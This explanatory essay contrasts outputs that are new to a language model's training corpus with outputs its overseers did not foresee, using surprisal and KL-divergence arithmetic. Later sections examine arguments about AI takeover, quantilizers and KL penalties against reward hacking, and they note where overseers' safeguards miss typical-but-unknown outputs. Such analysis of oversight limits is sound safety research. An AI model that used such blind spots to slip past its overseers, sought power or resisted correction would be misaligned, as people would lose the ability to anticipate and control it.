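# Novelty relative to the training data versus unpredictability to human overseers

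## What is the difference between being new to the training data and being unforeseen by overseers?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from them. Its developers set those probabilities by training the program on a very large collection of writing, the training corpus. An output is *new to the corpus* if it has no close counterpart in the training text. It is *unforeseen* if the people who supervise the program, its overseers, had given it little or no probability beforehand. The two are easy to confuse, but a program that imitates what people have already written can still surprise its overseers, because a vast number of people wrote the corpus and the overseers are a small group who have read almost none of it.

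### How a model comes to resemble its corpus

Developers start by gathering text from across the internet and cleaning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes teams that remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pre-training, the program receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model.

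After the words "the recipe calls for two cups of", a large corpus often has "flour", somewhat less often "sugar", and hardly ever "gravel". A well-trained base model roughly reproduces these proportions. If "flour" makes up forty per cent of the continuations in the corpus, the model will write "flour" about four times in ten, add it to the text so far, and go on to the next token. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the training text as coming from a probability distribution *p*, and the base model as an estimate of *p*. The model's outputs therefore tend to be typical of what follows a given context in the corpus.

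An output is typical if it has a fairly high probability in the corpus *given the context in which the model produces it*. Advice on rehairing a violin bow is a tiny fraction of all text, but it is ordinary in a conversation between violin makers. So a method that few people know can still be the most probable continuation when the prompt describes the problem that specialists use it to solve.

Text can be typical of the training data without being copied from it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that recited random training documents would make no errors if the documents had none, but it would fail to estimate the distribution. Trained models give some probability to sentences that never occurred in the corpus, so fitting the corpus well can produce new statements. When the researchers asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all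 wrong. Each answer looks like the birthday statements in the corpus, though the claim presumably has no source there. The researchers also tie the rate of such errors to the corpus. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Current models do more than imitate their training data, because developers further train them by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when a human rater or an automatic check scores them highly. For instance, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialist models this way for mathematics, coding and other domains, then merged their abilities into one model.

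### Who the overseers are

Overseers are the people who develop a model, design its tests, grade its outputs and review it. They work at different stages, and the stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show how little each person sees. Data workers help select and clean the corpus. Raters judge which outputs people would prefer. Testers probe the model between rounds of training, and after release other staff review user feedback and performance measures. Someone who filtered web pages may never see an output, while a rater may see thousands of outputs and know nothing about which pages went into the corpus.

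Developers have also reduced human review in some parts of training. For tasks without a checkable answer, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a procedure in which the model grades outputs against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. This may well be a sensible use of scarce labour, but it means that an output can shape the final model without anyone having looked at it.

Overseers are many people with partial views, so for practical purposes an output is foreseen only when someone who could act on the expectation had it. A contractor who would have predicted the output, but whom nobody asked, doesn't help the people who design the tests.

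### Two properties, two bodies of knowledge

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) draws a similar distinction in research on learning in animals and machines. It criticizes researchers for using the two words almost interchangeably and separates them by mechanism. An event is novel if a search of memory finds no close enough match, and surprising if it violates a prediction. A locked car door is familiar, but it surprises someone who thought they had just pressed the unlock button.

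Their best example is a comic piece that the composer Peter Schickele wrote under the name P.D.Q. Bach. It quotes a famous Beethoven theme but replaces Beethoven's ending with a banal one, and listeners burst out laughing. In Western music at large, Beethoven's continuation is rare, with a probability below 0.007, and Schickele's is far more common. The audience laughs because it expected Beethoven's ending at that moment, so an ending that is typical of music as a whole comes as a shock.

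*Surprise and novelty in the brain* (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a later review, separates novelty from surprise by whether context matters. Novelty is unfamiliarity regardless of context, so it depends only on past encounters with the thing, while surprise is unexpectedness given the context. Suppose a screen alternates between a red square and a red circle. A red circle that appears out of turn is familiar but unexpected. If the pattern then switches to a blue square followed by a blue triangle, the triangle is still fairly unfamiliar the second time it appears, but the viewer expects it. As some physiological support for the distinction, the review cites an experiment in which some neurons in the visual cortex of mice responded strongly to new images but not to familiar images that broke a predictable sequence.

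In all of these studies, the memory and the predictions belong to the same animal or person. With a language model, an output is novel relative to the training corpus, but the predictions it may violate are the overseers'. Barto and colleagues suspect that surprise accompanies novelty often and perhaps always, because a creature that constantly makes predictions could not have predicted something of which it has no record. That argument requires the predictions to draw on the memory, but overseers get their expectations from their schooling, their jobs and their earlier dealings with models, which overlap with only a small part of the corpus.

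In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve has had an idea of her own, though Shakespeare had it first. Boden is interested in the person who comes up with the idea, but the distinction also works for the person who receives it. If an overseer has never met an idea, it will surprise them just as much even if ten thousand web pages contain it.

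Boden also compares exploring a style of thought to a drive in the country. A driver leaves the motorway and finds a small road they didn't know about, although it was on the map in their car. If the corpus is the map and the overseer is the driver, an output can be in the corpus and still surprise the overseer.

The parallel with Boden is imperfect because, for her, whatever is new in history is also new to the person who thinks of it, whereas something new to the corpus may already be known to overseers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose developers stopped collecting data in March 2026. A statement about an event in April could be new to that corpus but familiar to anyone who follows the news. A statement can therefore be new to the corpus only, to overseers only, to both, or to neither.

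| | Overseers foresaw it | Overseers did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical of the corpus** | A user asks for a thank-you note and gets a polite thank-you note. | A user has a ring stuck on a swollen finger. The model suggests winding thread round the finger, a trick that emergency nurses use and the overseers have never heard of. |
| **New to the corpus** | A user asks for a random password. The model runs a random generator and returns sixteen fresh characters. | A user asks for a birthday verse for a cat, and the model makes a pun that nobody has made before. |

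The ring example matters most for what follows. The thread trick is little known outside one specialty but common among its practitioners, so a model can suggest it without doing anything unusual by the standard of its training data. More serious examples of the same kind as the cat verse include proofs that no mathematician had written down.

There are about 4 × 10³¹ strings of sixteen ordinary keyboard characters, so the overseers gave the exact password practically no probability. It still counts as foreseen because they expected that kind of output. Barto and colleagues discuss the same puzzle with a television screen full of static, where every frame is wildly improbable but nobody is surprised after a minute. They also cite a lottery example, in which a draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would astonish people and a draw of 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41 would not, although the two are equally likely.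 People expect a draw with no simple pattern, and only the second fits that description. Whether overseers foresaw an output therefore depends on how one describes it, and so does whether the output is new. Almost any thirty-word sentence is new as an exact string, which is why the definition refers to a close counterpart.

Text that is rare in the training data, such as a method that appears on a single forgotten web page, is neither typical of the data nor new to it. As Barto and colleagues note, an event that happened once may get a low estimated probability of happening again and still be familiar when it does. Overseers are, if anything, less likely to know of the method on the forgotten page than of the thread trick.

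An overseer could in principle study every document behind an output and still not foresee it, because they had never put the documents together. One of the kinds of surprise Boden lists is noticing for the first time that an idea fits a way of thinking one already had. Similarly, someone can learn the rules of chess without foreseeing the games played under them.

### How much more the corpus holds than a person can read

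We can calculate how far a person's reading falls short of a corpus. To estimate the vocabulary of English speakers in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) first had to work out how many words people encounter in a lifetime. They imagined someone who reads 300 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, every day from birth. That reader gets through 105 million words a year and 6.3 billion by the age of sixty. Someone who encounters language only in conversation reaches a little over 700 million by the same age, counting their own speech.

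By comparison, *Motif 3* describes training on about 12.5 trillion tokens from a pool that grew to 57 datasets, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, a usual rule of thumb for English, 32 trillion tokens come to 24 trillion words, or about 3,800 lifetimes of the record reader. A more realistic reader, at one hour a day, takes in about 390 million words in sixty years and would need around 60,000 lifetimes.

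These ratios exaggerate the gap in knowledge, because web pages repeat one another and a person who understands how a lock works doesn't need hundreds more explanations. The vocabulary study allows a rough correction, because it also estimates how many *different* strings of letters a given amount of text contains. By sixty, the record reader has met about 543,000. By the same formula, an English web corpus of about one trillion words contains about 9.6 million. That corpus is about 160 times as long as the reader's lifetime intake but only about 18 times as varied. Many of the extra strings are names, misspellings and foreign words, so the factor of 18 doesn't measure the gap in knowledge either. But the corpus was still adding new, rare strings at the trillion-word mark.

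A model's exposure to language differs most from a person's when it comes to rare things. Suppose an expression turns up once in every ten billion words, evenly spread. The record reader has slightly less than even odds of meeting it once in sixty years. A corpus of 24 trillion words contains it about 2,400 times, which may well be enough for a model to learn how people use it. Real expressions are not evenly spread, so an outsider's odds can be even lower. A trade term may come up every week for people in the trade and never for anyone else. Developers also seek out such material. DeepSeek put particular emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports, and enlarged the multilingual part of its corpus to capture what it calls "long-tail knowledge across different cultures".

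A team of overseers knows more than a single overseer does. How much more depends on how much its members' knowledge differs, since a hundred software engineers have mostly read the same things.

### The inference and the premise it hides

One argument for the safety of models trained on human text is that such a model imitates its corpus, so what it does is typical of what people write, and its overseers would have expected it. They can guard against what they expect, for example by testing for it or by withholding the access the model would need. On this view, only a model that departed from human text could catch its overseers unprepared.

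Overseers can be counted on to expect what is typical of the training data only if they know what is typical across the whole corpus. They also need to know this for each context, since the thread trick is typical only when somebody has a ring stuck. Overseers do know what is typical in thank-you notes, and they will know about the thread trick if one of them has worked in an emergency department and somebody thought to ask that person. A team has no obvious way to check its own knowledge for gaps, because people can't list things they have never heard of.

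A defender of the argument can reply that overseers need to foresee only the kind of output, not each output, as with the password. They may never have heard of the thread trick, but they surely expected the model to give practical first-aid advice. This reply is partly right, but a loose enough description ("it will produce some text") covers every output and gives nobody anything to guard against. The relevant description is the one a safeguard has to use. A rule against harmful advice stops a harmful piece of advice only if whoever applies the rule can tell that it is harmful.

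An overseer who did not anticipate an output may still recognise what it is when it appears, which provides a second line of defence. This takes only a moment's thought with the thread and the ring, but it may take years of training with a change to a chemical procedure or cryptographic code. In those cases, an overseer who failed to anticipate the output may also fail to recognise it.

The argument's opening claim, that the model imitates its corpus, is open to doubt for a separate reason. Reinforcement learning can make a model frequently produce kinds of output that were rare in its training text. But the hidden premise would be just as doubtful for a base model that matched its corpus perfectly.

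## How can the two properties be expressed in numbers?

Two probability distributions are enough to work out how badly that premise fails in a given case. For a fixed context, such as a user's question and everything that came before it, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the output *x* in the corpus, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that an overseer gave it beforehand. An output is typical if *p*(*x*) is fairly high and unforeseen if *q*(*x*) is close to zero, and it can be both because the two probabilities can differ.

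### Surprise from a perfect imitator

The *surprisal* of an event, in bits, is log₂(1/*r*), where *r* is the probability an observer gave it. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of one bit. Each further bit halves the probability, so ten bits correspond to about one chance in a thousand and twenty bits to about one in a million. Barto and colleagues note that surprisal is always relative to a context or a model, even when the formula leaves it out. The same output therefore has a surprisal of log₂(1/*p*) for a reader who knows the corpus perfectly and log₂(1/*q*) for the overseer.

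Now suppose that a base model imitates its corpus perfectly and produces each output with exactly the probability *p*(*x*). To find the overseer's average surprisal, weight the surprisal of each output by how often the model produces it:

average surprisal = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*q*(*x*))

Since 1/*q* equals 1/*p* times *p*/*q*, the logarithm splits into a sum:

average surprisal = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*p*(*x*)) + Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

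H(*p*) is the entropy of *p*, the average surprisal that even a perfect forecaster would have, because the model chooses among its options at random. KL(*p*‖*q*) is the KL divergence from *p* to *q*, the extra average surprisal that the overseer has because their forecast is wrong.

The KL divergence can't be negative because the natural logarithm of any positive number *t* is at most *t* − 1, with equality only when *t* is 1. Setting *t* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) and averaging over *p* shows that the average logarithm of *q*/*p* is at most Σ*q* − Σ*p*, which is at most zero. The divergence is the average logarithm of *p*/*q*, which has the opposite sign, so it is at least zero. It equals zero only if *q* equals *p* everywhere. So a model that is perfectly typical of its corpus can still surprise an overseer more than its own randomness accounts for if the overseer's forecast differs from the corpus.

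Suppose half the answers in the corpus to a question about a stuck jar lid recommend hot water, a quarter a rubber glove and a quarter tapping the rim. Someone who knows these proportions has an average surprisal of 1.5 bits. An overseer who expects tapping half the time and the other two a quarter each has an average of 1.75 bits. The difference of 0.25 bits is the KL divergence. If an overseer gave the rubber glove a probability of zero, that answer would have infinite surprisal, which would make the average infinite too.

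*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) applies the same identity to a model's loss, which is the model's average surprisal as it predicts text. The loss equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. Here the model makes the forecast, whereas in the derivation above the overseer forecasts the model's output. Pre-training reduces the divergence from the data to the model but does not change the overseer's forecast.

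The derivation also does not depend on *p* describing human text. If reinforcement learning has changed the model, the result still holds with the model's actual output probabilities in place of *p*. Developers often add a KL penalty to such training, but this penalty measures how far the model diverges from an earlier model and does not involve *q*.

### A corpus made of specialties

A web-scale corpus contains writing from many specialties, so we can model it as a mixture. Each specialty *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the corpus and has its own distribution *p*ₖ. The probability of an output *x* is the sum of *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(*x*) over all specialties. A context changes the weights, because some words are much more common in one specialty than in the others.

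As an invented example, suppose that clock repair fills one document in 10,000, that its practitioners use a certain tactic for freeing a seized part 30 per cent of the time, and that nobody else uses it. Without any context, the tactic has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003, or 15.0 bits. In a context that clearly identifies clock repair, its probability is 0.3, or 1.7 bits. The context accounts for the difference of 13.3 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 10,000.

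A small amount of text is enough to do this. Suppose each technical term in the user's question is a hundred times as common in writing about clock repair as elsewhere, and that the terms are independent evidence.

| Technical terms in the question | Probability that the topic is clock repair | Probability of the tactic | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 15.0 bits |
| One | 0.01 | 0.003 | 8.4 bits |
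| Two | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2.7 bits |
| Three | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.8 bits |

Three words of jargon in the context can turn an extremely rare output into an ordinary one. A model that has learned the corpus well will assign that output a higher probability after those words, but an overseer who doesn't know the jargon may have no reason to change their forecast.

Someone who knew the corpus perfectly could be surprised too, if they had to make their forecast before seeing any prompts. They would correctly give the tactic a probability of 0.00003, and its appearance would still have a surprisal of 15 bits. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) recall in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that extra context never increases entropy. Over short stretches of text, they found that their models' average surprisal fell by about a fifth with each doubling of the context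 in simple stories, and by about a sixth in Wikipedia articles. A test designer who has to imagine future conversations forecasts with less context than the model will have when it answers.

Suppose two overseers both see the prompt. One has never worked with clocks and would have given the tactic a probability of one in a million. The other is a clock restorer and gave it 0.25. When the model uses the tactic, the restorer gets 2 bits of surprise and the outsider gets 19.9. The model's randomness accounts for 1.7 of the outsider's bits, which any overseer would have faced. The other 18.2 come from the outsider's ignorance of the trade.

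These figures are for the occasions when the tactic appears. For the average over all answers in this context, reduce the outcomes to "tactic" and "anything else". The outsider's KL divergence is then

0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.000001) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.999999) ≈ 5.46 − 0.36 ≈ 5.1 bits

The entropy is about 0.9 bits, so the outsider's average surprisal is about 6.0 bits. The restorer's forecast of 0.25 was also slightly wrong, but a small error about a common outcome adds very little divergence, in this case only 0.009 bits. The outsider's divergence is much larger because they gave a tiny probability to something that happens three times in ten.

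An overseer can make a mistake this large about one trade and still have an excellent overall score. If users ask about clock repair as often as people write about it, the topic comes up in one conversation in 10,000, and the outsider's 5.1 bits add only 0.0005 bits to their average across all conversations. But a service that handles ten million conversations a day would have a thousand about clock repair and would use the tactic in about 300 of them.

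Adding one specialist can make a tactic much less surprising to a team. Suppose ten overseers average their forecasts, and only one of them is a restorer. The pooled probability is about 0.025, so the tactic carries 5.3 bits of surprise instead of 19.9. In general, when *n* people average their forecasts equally, the surprise is at most log₂(*n*) bits greater than it is for the best-informed member. That difference is at most 3.3 bits for ten people and 6.6 for a hundred. This limit applies only if the team asks everyone and counts every answer.

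This kind of surprise can also wear off quickly. Barto and colleagues contrast surprisal with *Bayesian surprise*, Itti and Baldi's measure of how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. Suppose the outsider gave the tactic a probability of one in a million because they doubted that it existed. They thought there was about a three in a million chance that it was a standard method, which the model would use 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise they expected never to see it. The first appearance convinces them that it is a standard method. This shifts their beliefs by 18.2 bits, and the next appearance has a surprisal of only 1.7 bits. But they have to recognise the tactic when it first appears, and if it is harmful, that may be too late to prevent the harm.

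### How finely to describe an output

The calculation above reduced every possible answer to two outcomes. Without this kind of reduction, surprisal is useless for long texts. If each token carries two bits of uncertainty on average, even for someone who knows *p* perfectly, a 500-token answer carries about 1,000 bits, which corresponds to a probability of around 10⁻³⁰¹. Even a dull answer of that length is therefore extremely improbable word for word.

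An overseer also could not find the unusual answers by looking for unusually high total surprisal. If the surprisal of a single token typically varies by three bits either way, and the tokens vary independently, the total for 500 tokens varies by about 67 bits. The outsider's 19.9 bits for the tactic would be too small to distinguish from this ordinary variation in wording.

Barto and colleagues describe a remedy from Palm's book *Novelty, Information, and Surprise*, the source of the lottery example. Palm sorts outcomes into classes by how an observer would describe them, then calculates surprise from the probability of the whole class. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, every exact draw carries 23.7 bits of surprise. If the observer's only classes are "the first or last six numbers" and "no simple pattern", then 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 carries 22.7 bits and an ordinary draw carries less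 than a millionth of a bit. For a language model, the classes would be kinds of action, such as recommending a certain treatment or running a certain type of command.

Merging classes can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. This is because the divergence over exact texts equals the divergence over classes plus the average divergence within them, and neither part can be negative. Putting all texts in a single class makes the divergence zero, so every overseer appears to predict perfectly. Conversely, someone could make overseers look ignorant by splitting the classes so finely that nobody could have predicted the right one.

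Since a safeguard has to act on the description, two outputs belong in different classes if an overseer would block one and allow the other. Overseers have to define the classes and make their forecasts before seeing the output, because it is easy to find a description that fits afterwards.

### Presence, frequency and probability in context

People arguing about what is "in the training data" often conflate three quantities: whether something occurs in the corpus at all, how often it occurs, and how probable it is in a particular context.

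The clock tactic occurs in the corpus, rarely overall but often in context. In a corpus of ten billion documents, a rate of 0.00003 means 300,000 documents. The word "gravel" is far more frequent in ordinary English, but it is very improbable after "the recipe calls for two cups of". A method described on only one web page has a frequency close to zero, but if a prompt repeats the first half of that page word for word, the most probable continuation in the corpus is the second half.

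Finding the tactic in the corpus therefore shows only that it is present, not how likely the model is to use it, and still less whether an overseer would have expected it. Novelty and low probability also don't always match. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, found only moderate correlations between models' surprisal and labels of how novel a metaphor is.

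### Move 37

The best-known number for a surprising output comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have considered placing one. Google, DeepMind's owner, wrote that "based on our data" a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing the move. That probability corresponds to 13.3 bits of surprisal.

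Google did not explain how it derived the one-in-10,000 estimate. AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, played by strong amateurs on an internet server, and the estimate probably came from such a network. The network predicted the human's actual move 57 per cent of the time, but its estimates for very rare moves are harder to trust, because checking a figure of one in 10,000 takes a great many positions. The figure is therefore a rough estimate of what strong amateurs would do, and only indirectly an estimate for professionals.

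About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of playing the move, or 8.3 bits. By Google's estimate, a human was therefore about thirty times less likely to play it than a random player, because human players had learned to avoid it.

Move 37 surprised the experts. In the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, a Go player recounts how Michael Redmond, a top professional commentating live, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took unusually long to reply. On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, he says he had thought of the program as merely a machine, "but when I saw this move, I changed my mind."

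In the same discussion, the main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before it searches ahead. The move therefore carries 13.3 bits of surprise under the estimate of human play and 2 bits under KataGo's. The developer also points out that other moves were about equally strong, and that stronger programs see little change in the balance of the game after this one. The size of the surprise was therefore a poor guide to how much the move mattered.

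In the fourth game Lee played a move, the 78th, to which Google also gave one chance in 10,000, and he went on to win. Two such moves within days, one by each player, may be less of a coincidence than they seem, because one in 10,000 is the probability of a human playing at one particular point. If nearly all the 325 empty points were that unlikely, their probabilities would still add up to about 3 per cent, so a human might play *some* move of this kind as often as once in thirty turns. The true rate is probably well below that upper limit, but it could still be far above one in 10,000.

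AlphaGo's overseers were in much the same position as the audience. One of its creators said the team had no idea what moves it would come up with. They could have expected it to play well, but Google wrote that the final score of four games to one surprised its own people too. Unlike the clock tactic, move 37 was atypical of the human games AlphaGo had learned from, because the program had gone on to improve by playing against itself. Since the move was atypical as well as unforeseen, it can't show that typical outputs surprise people.

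### Estimating *q* and *p*

Overseers rarely write *q* down, and they couldn't do so for exact wording, because nobody can state probabilities for some 50,000 possible tokens. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tried to recover people's forecasts for ordinary web text indirectly. They showed 54 people passages with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from a small language model. The participants gave the probability that a particular candidate was right, with payoffs designed to reward honest answers. The researchers used 1,640 such comparisons to reconstruct an average surprisal, which was higher than that of language models that were small even in 2022. In a simpler test, 60 people guessed the next token correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from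 2020.

To reach their estimate, Shlegeris and colleagues had to assume that all their participants shared the same forecast. For a team that includes one clock restorer, that assumption would erase the difference that matters, which is between the restorer's forecast and everyone else's. Predicting the next token is also a different skill from predicting what a model will do, and an overseer who is hopeless at the first might be quite good at the second. Forecasting from a short list of actions would at least be practical.

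An overseer who has never heard of the clock tactic has not assigned it any probability, not even one in a million. Barto and colleagues object on related grounds to defining novelty as low probability, because the definition assumes an observer can represent every possible outcome in advance. A partial remedy is to reserve some probability for "a method I don't know". Reserving 5 per cent adds less than 0.1 bits of surprise whenever something familiar happens, and it cuts the outsider's surprise at the clock tactic from 19.9 bits to 4.3. The forecast is then more honest, but the overseer still has no idea what to test for.

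The corpus distribution *p* is easier to estimate, since one can count how often sequences occur in the existing text. But counting fails for long contexts, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length and most real conversations match nothing in the corpus word for word. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated the entropy of text from the losses of trained models. By the identity above, a model's loss can't be lower than the true entropy, so this gives only an upper limit. With their largest training sets, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, much less than a typical conversation.

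The problem is worse for a single output. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can tell, without asking humans, how much of a model's loss on one word was unavoidable and how much was the model's error. The outsider's 19.9 bits could be split into 1.7 and 18.2 only because the example stipulated *p*. In practice, researchers substitute another model's probabilities for *p*, and a low average loss is weak evidence that those probabilities are right for a small trade. A model could be far off about clock repair and still have a low average loss, since one document in 10,000 barely affects the average.

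## Does staying close to human text protect overseers from surprises?

Some safety arguments rely on a system staying close to human behaviour, but don't require overseers to know what that behaviour includes. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the most direct one in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider imitation learners, programs that learn to predict what a person would do next and then do it. A base model is an imitation learner whose actions are pieces of text.

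### Why a good imitator would not take over the world

Cohen and Hutter conclude that an advanced imitation learner would very probably not take control of humanity and then let it die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A program that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who predicts otherwise should have to justify every step of their prediction, because training pushes the program towards being indistinguishable from people.

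In the notation of the previous section, the argument requires the probability of a takeover to be tiny under *p*, and the model to be close to *p*. It doesn't depend on the overseer's forecast *q*, because its conclusion is that the imitator won't attempt a takeover, not that overseers will foresee an attempt. The gap between the corpus and the overseers' knowledge is therefore not an objection to the argument.

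Because of that gap, we can't assume that overseers will have anticipated whatever is typical, as the clock-repair tactic showed. But the tactic doesn't undermine Cohen and Hutter's argument, since human restorers use it three times in ten and this hasn't caused human extinction.

The argument requires so little of overseers because its conclusion is narrow. People have never taken over the world, but they have committed fraud, written malicious software and poisoned their relatives, so a faithful imitator would give such acts some probability in the right context. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues including Cohen, warns that training on human writing may also lead a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

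Someone might also object that nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so history is poor evidence of what a person with superhuman abilities would do. The premise about extinction helps with part of this objection, because most people with such power would presumably still want other people around. It is less reassuring about an imitator that rules humanity without killing it.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments against their view, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator that hijacks its behaviour. Two of them concern what is typical. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent machine. In such a story the machine takes over, so a takeover would be the typical continuation. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model would not normally make this inference unless somebody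 deliberately set up the story. Even then it would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world and could only describe the plan in general terms, so connecting the author's keyboard to the internet would not endanger the world.

This reply works because no human knows how to take over the world, so it does not cover things that some humans know how to do. A novelist who used to restore clocks can write a character who frees a seized clock part by a method that really works, and a model that imitates the novelist can do the same.

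The other argument, from the researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". If people happened to act optimally in some of the contexts in the data, an imitator might learn the simpler rule for those contexts, and the best possible way might involve seizing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all its data at once, and that "human in most contexts, optimal in A, B and C" is a complicated explanation. They also point out that no human has ever taken over the world just to be sure of reaching a goal, so even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from optimal behaviour in this sense. Their reply seems right for contexts like those in the data. But in an entirely new context, the data cannot show directly what a human would do, which matters for the theorem described below.

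Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Developers train current models with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument applies to those models only if something keeps them close to human behaviour.

### Quantilizers

One proposal is to let a system optimize, but only among plans that people might plausibly have chosen. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method of this kind that its researcher Jessica Taylor devised and published in 2016. A *quantilizer* chooses a plan as follows:

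1. It starts from a base distribution over plans, for instance one that weights each plan by how likely a person is to carry it out.
2. It scores every plan with a utility function, which may leave out things that people care about.
3. It keeps the best-scoring plans until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches a chosen fraction *f*, and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

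With *f* = 0.01, one could approximate this by drawing 1,000 plans from the base distribution and picking one of the ten with the highest scores. With *f* = 1, the system only imitates, and as *f* approaches zero, it becomes an optimizer that chooses the best plan a human might have thought of.

Suppose that plan *x* has a base probability of *D*(*x*) and causes harm *h*(*x*), which is never negative. The remaining plans have a total probability of *f*, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by *f* to make them add up to 1. Each discarded plan has a probability of zero. If a plan sits exactly on the boundary, the quantilizer includes only the part of its probability that fits. No plan therefore ends up with a probability *Q*(*x*) above *D*(*x*)/*f*, and

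expected harm = Σ *Q*(*x*)*h*(*x*) ≤ (1/*f*) × Σ *D*(*x*)*h*(*x*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*f* times what it would be under the base distribution. For example, if a harmful plan has a base probability of 1 in 100,000 and *f* is 0.01, its probability can rise to at most 1 in 1,000. The sampling version gives the same result. A thousand draws include the plan about 1 per cent of the time. If the utility function overrates the plan, it will be among the ten highest-rated draws, and the system will pick it one time in ten.

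*How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that this is the best guarantee available when the utility function can overlook harms but not benefits. The post *when to use quantilization* explains that human plans make a sensible baseline because a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

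Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if plans can have large benefits, as well as harms, that the utility function leaves out. Suppose people's double-checking prevents as much damage as their occasional recklessness causes, and the utility function measures only speed. The average human plan then does no net damage, but the fastest 1 per cent of plans may include all the recklessness and none of the checking.

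Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, with human players as the base distribution. The quantilizers did better by the designers' real standard than systems that maximized a flawed score. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, which involved a hopping robot, and it needed *f* = 0.01 to do so.

The guarantee also covers only a single choice. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes three choices in a row with *f* = 0.01, the probability of each choice can rise by a factor of 100, so the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of a million.

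MIRI describes the base distribution as steering the system towards "safer and more predictable strategies". The bound supports "safer", given its assumptions, but whether a strategy is predictable depends on who is predicting. In a conversation about clocks, the tactic for freeing a seized part has a base probability of 0.3. Dividing by 0.01 gives an upper bound of 30, which places no limit on the tactic because no probability can exceed 1. If the tactic scores well, the quantilizer may use it every time, even though an overseer who doesn't repair clocks gives it one chance in a million.

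Overseers could misjudge the bound for the same reason, because it is a multiple of the harm in the base distribution and they have to know how large that harm is. If the tactic were harmful, the outsider would calculate that a quantilizer with *f* = 0.01 would use it in at most one in 10,000 conversations of this kind, when the bound actually allows it in every one.

### The KL penalty

Developers have more often kept models close to human text with a KL penalty. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, sets out, reinforcement learning then maximizes

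reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To measure the divergence, developers sample many responses from the trained model, calculate the log-probability of each response under both models, and average the difference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as intended to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

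The penalty is high for outputs that have a low probability under the reference model. It does not depend on the overseer's forecast *q*.

Suppose the reference is a base model that matches its corpus, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the clock tactic from *p* to 1. If the trained model still varies its wording as the base model did, its divergence from the base model is log₂(1/*p*). That is 1.7 bits when *p* is 0.3 and 15 bits when *p* is 0.00003. The penalty is therefore lowest where specialists would find the tactic ordinary, but an outsider who gives it one chance in a million has a surprise of 19.9 bits in either case. Doubling the tactic's frequency from 0.3 to 0.6 produces a divergence of less than 0.3 bits.

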